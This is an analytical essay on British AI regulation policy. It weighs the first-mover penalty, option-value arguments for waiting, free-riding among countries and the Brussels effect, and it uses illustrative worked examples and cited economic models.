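Six days later Reynolds warned that legislating alone could cost Britain access to foreign models. Filled out a little, his argument runs as follows:

1. American companies develop the best models first, and Chinese companies follow after a lag.
2. If Britain made outside testing before release a legal duty, these companies might withhold their models from Britain.
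3. Losing the models would do Britain more harm than the duty would prevent.
4. If many countries had the same duty, companies would have little reason to single Britain out.
5. Britain should therefore seek an international agreement before it legislates.

Reynolds did not explicitly say that many countries share the duty, but without that point he would have no reason to prefer an agreement. He expects the first-mover penalty, P, to exceed the rule's benefit, B, for a country that acts alone, and he expects P to shrink once others join.

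He also argued that making the risks go away was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). This is a claim that B is small. A British law cannot remove the risk from models built abroad, but hardly any safety law removes a risk completely. The question is whether testing would reduce the risk enough to be worth the cost.

Reynolds is broadly right about where companies develop the best models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American owner could move work elsewhere.

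Whether developers would withhold their models is much less certain, and depends on the kind of access. A developer that refused to sell to British customers would lose revenue, but it could end AISI's early access, which it gives as a favour, without losing any sales. Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its dangerous capabilities and gave it to selected partners instead. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. A British rule about models on sale might not apply to a model like Mythos, which the public could not buy. Officials' fear that AISI would lose early access is therefore more plausible than the fear that ordinary British customers would lose their models.

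There is some British evidence that a large technology company will accept a national rule. In the June debate, Lord Black pointed out that after Britain's competition authority imposed binding requirements on Google's search business, Google announced it would give publishers worldwide more control over the use of their work. Black chairs a trade body for news publishers, so he had an interest in the result. Google did stay in Britain, but it has a large, established search business to protect there, and the requirements did not make it submit a new product for testing before launch.

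Developers may not oppose a testing rule. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham told MPs that he had heard from people in the leading laboratories that "intervention is needed". Their support for intervention makes a boycott of Britain less likely, but it does not mean they would accept a British statute. A company might welcome rules that bind its competitors everywhere and still resent a test that only Britain requires.

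In discussing the harm from losing access, Reynolds treats the choice as all or nothing. A company might instead release a model in Britain a few weeks late, once it had passed the tests. The delay would harm British firms far less than never getting the model. Constantin reported that Reynolds also said proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules, but this holds only if the players would leave.

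An agreement would remove the penalty only if it bound developers in the United States and China. Under a voluntary Manchester Compact, a British statute would still go further than other countries' rules, and Reynolds could make the same argument in December 2027.

Byrne replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and he is right about the law. This refutes the claim that no single country could pass such a law. Reynolds also assumes that Britain can act when he warns about what would follow "if" it took a legal step. But Byrne's point does not show that Britain could take that step without much loss. The two men disagree mainly about how developers would respond.

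The government's own Cyber Security and Resilience Bill also conflicts somewhat with the claim that one country cannot act. It gained a further clause in October 2026, and ministers promised another amendment on 30 November. The bill brings data centres and managed IT providers under cyber security rules and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). It also allows further requirements to be added later, Business Quarter reported, though Burnham acknowledged that it does not fully deal with AI's wider problems.

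Ministers did not make this bill wait for the G20, although foreign companies run many of the data centres and IT services that British organisations use. The bill shows that the government thinks a national duty to report incidents is worthwhile in cyber security, and prompt incident reporting is part of what Burnham wants the G20 to agree for AI. But the bill does not refute the access argument about testing, because ministers can fairly say that a data centre in Britain cannot easily leave, whereas a developer can decline to offer a model there.

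### Was the condition the real reason?

The best way to judge whether the government means its condition is to look at what it did when earlier conditions were met. It also helps to check whether the government applies the same reasoning to similar cases.

| Date | What the government awaited | Did it happen? | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Regulators' experience of five principles | Partly, regulators had begun to apply them by 2024 | Kept the principles voluntary |
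| February 2024 | A mature understanding of risk | Unclear, it set no threshold | Lost office in July 2024 |
| July 2024 | Nothing, it promised a law | Not applicable | Published no bill |
| February 2025 | Alignment with the United States, according to press reports | Disputed, after the US order of June 2026 | Left the bill out of the 2026 King's Speech |
| 20 November 2026 | Nothing, it relied on existing regulators | Not applicable | Did not adopt the call for an AI bill |
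| 30 November 2026 | The Manchester Compact | Not due until November 2027 | Began international talks |
| 6 December 2026 | International safeguards, to protect access to models | Not yet | Rejected a legal duty to test |

New circumstances are one explanation for these changes. Trump's return made a clash with Washington more likely. AISI's early access became more valuable as models became more dangerous, so Britain had more to lose. AI that helps to build its successors is also a more international problem than a biased hiring tool in a British office. The two changes of prime minister also matter, because Labour was not bound by Sunak's conditions and Burnham need not share Starmer's priorities.

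The other explanation is that the conditions were never the real reason for not legislating. They changed from one government to the next, but no government passed an AI statute. Some of the new facts also strengthened the case for a law. AISI's letter of November 2026 was a warning from the body that Britain set up to understand the risks, and a government that had been waiting for that understanding would have treated the letter as a reason to prepare a bill. Burnham instead announced a cabinet committee and put his four principles forward for the G20. The Budget had already increased funding for testing frontier AI. None of these measures puts a duty on AI developers.

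Britain's treatment of earlier international texts is further evidence. In February 2025 it declined, along with the United States, to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 countries supported. It said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. In 2024 it had signed the Council of Europe's legally binding convention on AI and human rights, but it had not ratified it by February 2026, when Narayan told the human rights committee that he saw no significant obstacles, only a lot of work. No other signatory had ratified it either, according to an MP on the committee, so Britain was not unusually slow. Still, a government that says it needs international agreement before it can legislate might have been expected to ratify quickly.

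The evidence fits the second explanation better, though it does not show that ministers were dishonest. Concern about growth and investment appears throughout the period, from the title of the 2023 white paper to the reported fears of 2025 and Reynolds's warning about lost models. This concern probably did more than any of the stated conditions to keep a bill out of Parliament. Ministers legislated without waiting for anyone where they saw little economic risk, as with chatbots.

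Ministers could make the current condition more credible by publishing a draft frontier AI bill before the 2027 summit and saying what form of agreement would lead them to introduce it. When Britain's bank regulator delayed new capital rules to see what the United States would do, it at least set a new start date. Britain would not lose access to any model by drafting a bill, because developers would not have to obey it yet.

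## When waiting to learn is the right choice

Sunak's government said every country would need AI laws once people understood the risks better. Economists have studied this kind of delay since the 1970s and worked out fairly precisely when it makes sense.

The idea of waiting to learn comes from conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a society deciding whether to develop wild land. The society can still build later if it waits, but it can't get the wilderness back once it has built. If people may learn more about how much the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. The economist Claude Henry introduced a similar idea in the same year. The OECD defines this extra value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible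 commitment.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that couldn't resell a specialised factory may do better to wait for news about demand, even if the factory already looks profitable. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how their approach relates to the earlier work on the environment. Economists in both traditions call the gain from such a delay an option value.

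A government gains by postponing a rule if three things are true:

- The rule would be costly to reverse.
- Useful information will arrive while the government waits.
- The delay itself does little harm.

Arrow and Fisher gave a reason to hold back development. Applied to AI, their argument could favour holding back the technology rather than the rule, if the technology is harder to undo.

### A worked example

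Suppose a government is considering an AI rule that would last two years. The harm from AI is either 100 a year or 20 a year, with equal chance. The rule would remove the harm but cost 30 to set up and 50 a year to run. The government could repeal it after the first year. All the figures are invented, and a loss in the second year counts as much as one in the first.

If a government adopts the rule now, it finds out during the first year how large the harm is. It then keeps the rule if the harm is 100 and repeals it if the harm is 20, because spending 50 to prevent a harm of 20 would be wasteful.

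| Choice | If the harm is 100 a year | If the harm is 20 a year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | −30 + 50 + 50 = 70 | −30 − 30 + 0 = −60 | 5 |
| Wait, and learn the size of the harm anyway | 0 + 50 − 30 = 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lone mover's payoff from acting now is 5, because the rule prevents 110 of harm on average (B), costs 105 (C) and carries no first-mover penalty (P). Waiting is worth twice as much if the government will learn the size of the harm anyway, because it can then adopt the rule only if the harm prevented would exceed the cost. A country that would gain from adopting a rule alone can therefore gain more by postponing it.

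But waiting is worth nothing if the size of the harm becomes known only when some country has a rule. After a year the government would know no more than before. A rule with one year left to run would lose 20 on average, so the government would never adopt it. If the government is unsure whether the information will arrive without a rule, it should wait only if it thinks the information is more likely than not to arrive.

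The option to change course later can be a reason to act early as well as a reason to wait. If the government in the example could not repeal the rule and had to keep it for both years, adopting it now would lose 10 on average.

### Are AI rules costly to reverse?

In the example, waiting is better only because setting up the rule costs 30, which the government can't recover. If the set-up cost were below 20, acting now would be better even if the information were free. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for a licensing system with a new regulator than for a duty to report incidents.

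Legislatures can also change AI laws fairly easily, and far more easily than a society can restore a wilderness. The EU postponed its duties on high-risk systems before they took effect, and Colorado cut back its law. However, companies that had already prepared for the original rules could not get all their money back.

Some effects of AI are hard to undo. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies. Climate policymakers also have to weigh the benefit of learning more against the risk of changes that are hard to undo. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a simple model in which a planner can cut emissions now or first learn how sensitive the climate is to them. Waiting can be best if the planner learns quickly and the climate changes slowly. If learning is slow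 and the climate could soon pass a tipping point, it is better to act early.

### Will the information arrive?

Some information about AI becomes public without a rule requiring it. The evaluation organisation METR, for example, tests public AI models and publishes the results. But outsiders often need a company's permission to see the most useful evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a high level of access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but a government reading the report can't check most of the evidence behind them.

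A law requiring disclosure to a regulator would deal with that problem but leave some uncertainty. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the researchers who saw it.

People discover some of AI's harms by using it. Gans (2025) showed in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that if society can learn about harms only this way, that generally favours faster adoption, so that problems show up sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to schools and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

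Gans's argument is about delaying the technology. It also gives some support to delaying a rule that would stop people using AI, because such a rule would cut off information about the effects of using it. But it doesn't support delaying a duty to report those effects. If nobody collected the results, schools could use AI for years without anyone finding out what it did to pupils.

### What recent economic models recommend

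Economists have mostly asked how fast society should adopt AI, rather than when a government should pass a law. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that might turn out to be harmful and a society that learns about the risk over time. In the model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies adopt too fast if they don't bear all the damage they cause. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the suggested remedy was a tax on machine learning together with restrictions in particular sectors.

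Gans reaches a different conclusion from Acemoglu and Lensman largely because they make different assumptions about where information comes from. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both sources, so people learn from using the technology and as time passes. In its model, a regulator oversees a company that may know more than the regulator does and doesn't bear all the harm. The policy that performs best in the worst case limits how far the company can scale up the technology in each period, and the regulator changes the limit as it learns. In the model, a company chooses to stay below the limit because it has had bad news or wants to be able to stop later, and society gains from its caution too.

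The speed limit is a binding rule that the regulator adopts before it knows whether the technology is dangerous. In this model, uncertainty is a reason to adopt a rule that can change rather than wait until the uncertainty is gone. The result assumes that nobody can reverse a technology once it has spread, which is truer of published model weights than of a chatbot its owner can switch off.

Waiting also has to produce something. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that promises to cap the monthly risk of a catastrophe and to limit delays to AI development. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides. Nobody has measured this, and the regulator must commit before finding out.

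In Gan's scenario, AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A developer could instead put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow its original development path while putting any spare computing power into more safety research. This would cut the risk to 8% at the lowest research productivity for which the plan keeps both promises. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These numbers are illustrative, because they come from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The delay reduces risk only because the developer uses it for safety research. A pause in which all the computing power went to serving customers would produce no such research.

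Both of these models have only one regulator, so neither includes a second government that could watch how the first one's rule worked out.

### Several countries watching each other

Suppose several identical countries face the choice in the worked example, and all of them learn how large the harm is if any one of them adopts a rule. Acting is worth 5. Waiting is worth 10 if another country acts and 0 if none does. Each government would rather learn from another country's rule than try one itself, which is free-riding on experience.

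The countries choose at the same time. If one acts and the others wait, none of them has a reason to change its choice. With ten countries, that outcome is worth 95 in total, compared with 50 if all ten act. But every government would rather be one of the nine that wait, and the game doesn't determine which country acts.

If the governments can't settle that, the game has another equilibrium, called a mixed equilibrium, in which each acts with some probability. That probability can represent how unsure the others are about what that government will do. Each government must expect to get 5 from waiting, the same as from acting, or it would choose the better option. This happens when there is a 50% chance that at least one other country will act.

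| Number of countries | Chance that a given country acts | Chance that nobody acts | Average number that act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 0.74 |
| Very many | Close to 0 | 50% | 0.69 |

With two countries, each acts half the time, so both wait a quarter of the time. With ten, there only needs to be a 50% chance that at least one of the other nine acts, so each country can wait more often, 93% of the time. The chance that nobody acts is the 50% chance that nine countries all wait multiplied by the 93% chance that the tenth waits too, or about 46%. For n countries the chance is (1/2)^(n/(n−1)), which approaches one half as n grows.

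Each country gets 5 on average, however many countries there are, which is what it would have got by acting straight away with nobody to watch. The chance to learn from others therefore makes no country better off, because the times when nobody acts cancel out the gains from watching.

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, found the same problem among investors. In their model, some players have an investment opportunity, and having one is a sign that conditions are good. Those players can invest now or wait to see how many others invest. According to Ohio State University's lecture notes on the model, *Chamley and Gale, "Information Revelation and Strategic Delay"*, strategic delay cancels out all the gains from watching the market. Once there are many players, adding more only increases the number who delay. In the table, the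 average number of countries that act levels off in a similar way.

In Chamley and Gale's model, investors learn from whether others invest, not from how those investments turn out. Governments can learn both from a law's results and from its passage, which shows that the government that passed it thought it worthwhile. As the number of players becomes very large, the model predicts a period of little investment followed by either a surge or a collapse. Ohio State University notes that investment can collapse even when it would have been profitable. So if no country adopts an AI rule for several years, that is only weak evidence that the rule is bad.

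### Do governments really learn this way?

Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, models local governments choosing between a policy with known results and an experimental one. Each government ignores the benefit its experiment gives its neighbours, so governments tend to experiment too little. The problem gets worse when there are more governments, or when they are more alike and a neighbour's result reveals more about what would happen at home. The model has a mixed equilibrium, in which each government experiments with some probability, and others in which exactly one government experiments.

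How much countries can learn from each other also varies between AI rules. In the worked example, if a foreign rule has only a 40% chance of showing a country how large its own harm is, waiting is worth 4 at most, and acting is better. A developer sells much the same model everywhere, so other countries could learn a lot from one country's test results if its regulator published them. A bank's use of AI depends more on local customers and on the law it already has to follow. Waiting to learn therefore makes more sense for rules on developers than for rules on users, but free-riding is also most likely with rules on developers.

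Strumpf also found that if governments can choose between several experimental policies, each may learn more by trying one that its neighbour isn't trying. With AI rules, one country could test a reporting duty while another tried licensing.

It is hard to tell how often governments learn from each other. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares a model in which governments learn only from their own experience with one in which they also learn from other governments. The two models produce such similar patterns of adoption that much of the accepted evidence that policies spread could come from governments acting independently. Governments that can watch others have less incentive to experiment, according to Wikisum's *Volden, Ting, and Carpenter*, a set of student notes on the article. Volden and colleagues considered the evidence that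 governments learn from one another limited, but Gilardi (2010) thought this view might be too pessimistic.

Governments also copy laws without learning much. Strumpf recounts that ten American states copied a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typographical errors. A government that waits for a foreign AI law may copy its text without finding out whether the law worked.

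Climate policy provides some evidence against the free-riding prediction. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found that countries' climate actions tend to rise together over time, whereas free-riding would lead some countries to do less as others did more. Melnick attributes this to governments learning from each other's efforts whether a green transition is worthwhile. Such learning helps countries that act second, but the finding is less informative about how long everyone waits for the first country to act.

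### Could a small duty provide the information?

A government that lacks information has an option between a full rule and no rule. It could require developers to report incidents or test their models, and decide on the rest later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar point about companies adopting AI. The paper adds a cheap pilot to the usual choice between acting and waiting. The pilot is valuable for what the company learns, not for immediate income.

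Suppose that in the worked example a reporting duty costs 2 and reveals the size of the harm within a year. The government would then get 10 − 2 = 8 by adopting the duty now and delaying the rest of the rule. That is better than adopting the full rule now, and far better than waiting and learning nothing. Starting with the duty would be better than adopting the full rule now as long as the duty cost less than 5.

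A reporting duty would also make it less likely that everyone waits. With ten countries and a duty that costs 2, the chance that nobody acts falls from 46% to about 17%, because the first country to act gives up less. Governments would still have some reason to leave the duty to others, but much less.

The figures assume that the reports are informative. Companies might report late or leave things out, and a regulator without technical staff might not understand the reports. A reporting duty might also put the first country to adopt it at a disadvantage, if developers responded by withholding models there. But a government that postpones a rule because it knows too little should at least explain why it isn't collecting the information.

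### Early rules can lock in mistakes

Repealing a law may not undo its effects. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that the most important effects of AI regulation may appear long after it starts, and that small adjustments may not reverse them. By then companies may have reorganised around the rule. If so, the worked example is too optimistic in assuming that the government can undo a mistake by repealing the law after a year.

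There is some evidence that the law can discourage innovation. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of legal liability. However, Gans uses this to show that uncertainty about the law discourages innovation, and open-ended waiting prolongs that uncertainty. The finding therefore counts against such waiting as well as against an early, badly written rule.

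*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that regulators, by default, update rules for new technologies as they learn more. Gans also favours flexible rules in a study of how to direct innovation when its harms are uncertain. But companies can't plan around a rule that might change next month. A fixed review date, after which the rule lapses unless parliament renews it, would limit both this uncertainty and the risk of keeping an outdated rule.

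*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports another argument for delay. Critics say the possible threat from AI is neither imminent nor likely, so regulation aimed at it should wait until regulators know more. A low probability is a reason to give the harm less weight, and perhaps to have no rule, but it is a reason to wait only if regulators will know more later and can still act in time.

### Industries become harder to regulate as they grow

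In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing course is expensive.

In the worked example, this means the set-up cost rises while the government waits. If it rises from 30 to 40, waiting is worth only 5, the same as acting now. That increase is quite possible if hospitals and banks spend the year building their systems around models that don't meet the rule. If the cost reaches 50 or more, the government would never adopt the rule, even after learning that the harm was large.

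*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the case for strong intervention can weaken with time, even as governments learn more. Closing borders can slow a pandemic early on, when authorities know little, but may achieve nothing once the disease has spread. The example fits harms that spread from one system to another better than a biased hiring tool, which an employer can replace next year at about the same cost.

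Growth doesn't always protect an industry from regulation. A company with many customers in a country has more to lose by leaving it, as Google's response to Britain's competition authority suggests. So although delay tends to raise the cost of complying with a rule, it may make a company's threat to leave less credible.

### How fast AI is improving

Rapid AI progress makes each postponement riskier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that pace, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

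The trend does not depend on a single estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found an even shorter doubling time of 89 days since 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

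AI is also helping to speed up its own development. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean ten times the harm, since a more capable model could also be safer. But evidence about this year's models may be a poor guide to next year's, which makes waiting less informative. Rules also go out of date, especially those that name particular techniques or levels of computing power. A duty to report serious incidents should last longer, because it doesn't depend on how a model works.

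In the worked example, only harm done during the year of delay counts against waiting. If first-year harm in the worse case were above 110 instead of 100, acting now would be better. Greater harm in the second year makes no difference, because a government that had learned enough would have the rule in place by then. One short delay that produces information can therefore still be the right choice when progress is fast.

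Waiting to learn is much harder to justify when a country delays repeatedly, because each postponement exposes it to another year of more capable models. Britain's next date is the G20 summit in November 2027. If the current trend holds, AI time horizons will by then be about ten times as long as they were when Burnham announced the plan. If the summit ended with only a promise of more talks, Britain would need new evidence about those models to justify waiting another year.

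## The first-mover penalty and the Brussels effect

A government may know enough to write an AI rule and still expect to lose by adopting it first. Reynolds expects that Britain would lose this way. But large markets have sometimes gained by moving first, because foreign companies and governments adopted their rules.

### Costs that exist only because others have not acted

The first-mover penalty, P, would disappear if every comparable country adopted the same rule, while the ordinary cost, C, would remain. Suppose a country requires two months of testing before a new model can be sold there, and a model arrives five months after its American launch. Two of those months count toward C, because testing would take just as long if every country required it. The other three count toward P if the developer chose to serve unregulated markets first. In that case, a minister who blames all five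 months on acting alone overstates the penalty by two months.

The first-mover penalty matters only for rules that would be worth having if everyone adopted them. Suppose a rule's benefit, B, is 100 whatever other countries do, and its cost before the penalty, C, is 80. A penalty of 30 turns a gain of 20 into a loss of 10, so the country has a reason to wait for others. If the penalty is only 10, the country still gains 10 and should act alone. If C were 110, the rule would not be worth adopting even if every country had it.

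A country can pay the penalty in five ways:

- Companies or activities leave.
- Products arrive late or not at all.
- Investment goes to other countries.
- Trading partners retaliate.
- Later movers choose an incompatible standard.

Activities that can move easily are the most likely to leave. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, gives the example of a European tax on financial transactions, which could push trading to financial centres elsewhere. But she notes that companies have not moved to countries with weak pollution rules in the numbers people feared. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought a manufacturer could avoid EU rules on AI in machinery by moving its plant. But because moving is so expensive, they expected the rules to influence where companies build new plants more than whether they move existing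 ones.

Lost investment is hard to trace to a rule. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, found that the EU had failed to build an innovative technology economy. The European Commission responded by proposing to loosen its digital rules. But Bradford argued in 2024 that strict digital rules do not explain Europe's technological gap with the United States, according to The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America*. She blamed fragmented markets, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and immigration policy. If she is right, most of the gap would remain even if the United States copied every European rule, so most of it is not a penalty for moving first.

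The evidence of retaliation is clearer. The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and accepted American sanctions as a result. When it told foreign airlines to buy emission permits, it faced threats that they would buy Boeing planes instead of Airbus ones. Bradford thought in 2014 that a trade war was often too costly for the countries threatening it, but Washington has since become more willing to use tariffs. *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that after the Commission proposed looser digital rules, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms. European steelmakers could therefore continue to face tariffs because of the EU's digital rules.

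Moving first can also be an advantage when countries choose standards. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that companies that have already paid to meet the first law tend to keep following it, and that later legislators have a reason to make their own laws compatible with it.

### How one market's rules spread

The Brussels effect is the spread of a large market's rules beyond its borders without a treaty. Bradford introduced the term in the article *The Brussels Effect* (2012) to explain how the EU influences companies that have little say in its laws.

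The Brussels effect is de facto when companies choose to apply the EU's rule worldwide, and de jure when other governments copy it into law. The first can lead to the second. An American exporter that has already adapted its products may lobby for the same rule at home, so that competitors who sell only in the United States bear the cost too. Bradford found that governments often do not copy the rule, and that much global business follows EU rules while other countries keep their own.

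The Brussels effect doesn't require other governments to agree to a treaty or change their minds, because the EU regulates only its own market and companies adjust to avoid losing access to it. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term more broadly than Bradford, to include governments that copy an EU law because they admire it and rules that the EU promotes through negotiations. A count of countries with laws like the AI Act may therefore overstate the effect of the EU's market power.

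The idea grew out of the "California effect", which the political scientist David Vogel described in 1995. By Bradford's account, companies selling in California had to meet its strict consumer and environmental standards, and often found it cheaper to make all their products that way, so California in effect set the standard for other states. One difference is that the US federal government can override many Californian rules, whereas no foreign government can override the EU's.

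Bradford added a more exact account of when this happens. She gives five conditions:

1. **Market size.** The market must be worth more to companies than the cost of adapting. An EU directive on recycling cars had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars there, but it did affect Japanese and Korean ones.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** The regulator needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to fine companies or shut them out. Otherwise they can ignore the rules.
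3. **Strict standards.** A product that meets the strictest rule can usually be sold under looser ones too, so the strictest rule is the one that spreads.
4. **Targets that cannot move away.** European consumers stay in Europe, so a company must meet the rules to reach them. Capital can go elsewhere.
5. **Production that is cheaper to keep uniform.** If separate versions cost too much, a company that complies in Europe will comply everywhere.

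The first four conditions make companies comply in Europe, but a rule spreads only if the last is also true. Companies may follow one rule everywhere for legal as well as economic reasons. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the deal could not go ahead anywhere, even though American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge on only one side of the Atlantic. Minimum wages do not spread this way, since an employer can easily pay different wages in different countries.

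### A rule can spread and still hurt companies at home

The Brussels effect and the first-mover penalty can occur together. A rule on products sold in Europe applies to European and foreign companies alike, so it need not put European companies at a disadvantage there. But in Brazil or India, European companies may compete with companies that don't sell in Europe and so never had to adapt to the rule. Bradford points out that when the EU bans a product, American producers may face less European competition in countries that still allow it.

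When a rule spreads abroad, the penalty shrinks because more foreign competitors bear the same costs. The benefit can also grow if the harm crosses borders, because a model made safer for everyone is less likely to harm Europeans from abroad. The rule's ordinary cost changes little. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 100, an ordinary cost of 80 and a penalty of 30, the country that moved alone lost 10. If enough foreign companies complied to halve the penalty, that country would gain 5, although its companies would still be paying 15 because other countries had not acted.

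A rule can therefore cause real losses and have real influence, so evidence of either one doesn't settle whether the country was right to move first. More influence can also increase the part of the penalty that comes from retaliation. Washington has more reason to retaliate against a rule that changes what American companies sell in America than against one that changes only what they sell in Europe.

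### A forecast for AI from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast two years before the AI Act became law, basing it on the Commission's 2021 draft. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU, and then whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. It will sell that product elsewhere if the extra running costs and any lost sales abroad come to less than the cost of maintaining a second version.

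They expected the EU's market to be large enough, putting its share of the world AI market at no less than 15%, with some estimates above 20%. They also added a requirement Bradford had not discussed, that the companies be multinational. If every company sold in only one region, none could carry the rule abroad.

They had a mixed view of regulatory capacity. The draft allowed fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but the Commission planned only one to 25 extra staff in each member state. The draft also required training data to be complete and "free of errors". That is nearly impossible, and the requirement made them doubt how well the draft's writers understood AI.

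They thought the United States was unlikely to regulate AI more strictly than the EU, and that China might do so for private companies but probably not for its own government.

Siegmann and Anderljung did not expect European consumers to move away to escape the rules, but they thought suppliers might hold back. They warned that developers might launch in other markets first, and that smaller companies would find the costs of compliance hardest to bear. The Commission estimated that the AI Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%.

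Whether companies would keep their products uniform depended, according to the paper, on "early forking", meaning that two versions have to diverge early in development. A rule that requires different training data may force a company to train a second model, which is expensive. If a rule requires chatbots to identify themselves, a company only has to add a line of text. Tesla similarly met a European rule on driver assistance by cutting back Autopilot through a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

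| Type of AI | Would companies apply the EU rule elsewhere? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Likely | Companies tend to sell one version worldwide |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Training a second model is expensive |
| Hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Buyers may value compliance, but the systems may work less well |
| Chatbots and generated content | Likely for some, but weakly | Labels are easy to limit to Europe |
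| Credit scoring and government services | Unlikely | These markets are mostly national or regional |

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected other governments to copy parts of the act, especially smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU. New Zealand, for example, had already written the EU's CE safety mark into its own rules. They thought China was more likely than the US federal government to copy the act, and that California might copy it too.

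Some of these predictions cannot be checked yet. The EU's postponed requirements for AI in hiring and credit scoring have not taken effect, so companies have not had to decide whether to follow them outside the EU.

### Doubts about the Brussels effect

In a 2022 article that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, Alex Engler predicted that the AI Act would have a global impact but only a limited Brussels effect. The political scientist Daniel Drezner had argued more generally that rules converge when the great powers agree, and that rival standards emerge when they don't. Bradford replied that the stricter rule can win anyway, because companies follow it whatever their governments think. Lutnick's demand challenges both theories. He used tariffs to press the EU to change its standard, rather than promoting a rival one or telling American companies to ignore the EU's.

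Marco Almada and Anca Radu raised a different objection in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024). The AI Act is largely modelled on product safety law, which they consider a poor way to protect fundamental rights. If other countries copy it, the EU may spread its legal technique without the values it most wanted to promote.

More recent doubts concern whether the EU still wants strict rules. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam* reports that the EU now prioritizes competitiveness and is beginning to doubt whether its law on the largest digital platforms has increased competition. Google still has 87% of the European search market. Marco Perugini, an independent researcher, argues in *Europe's regulatory double bind* that the EU now loses control over its rules whether it enforces them or retreats. That seems too strong for its AI law, since the EU has delayed the main duties but not repealed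 them. Still, companies have less reason to redesign a product for the whole world if they think the rule may change again before it takes effect.

Bradford predicted in 2014 that the main limits on the EU's power would come from within. She also expected technology to make separate versions for different markets cheaper, which would weaken the effect even if the EU stayed strict. *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*, from the European think tank ECDPM, describes the effect as evolving, with the EU now needing to work with other countries as equal partners. That may be sensible policy, but it depends on other governments' consent, which makes it closer to negotiation than to what Bradford described.

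The threat of companies leaving has also received more attention. In May 2026 Bradford (2026) listed a paper in progress with Eileen Li on regulating technology giants "in the Shadow of Exit". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Illusion of Tech Exit* (2025) gives a reason to doubt such threats. In 2000 Yahoo rejected a French court's demand that it remove Nazi memorabilia from its site, then gave in when it faced large fines. But removing a few listings is much cheaper than retraining a model, so the case is weak evidence about rules that require deep changes.

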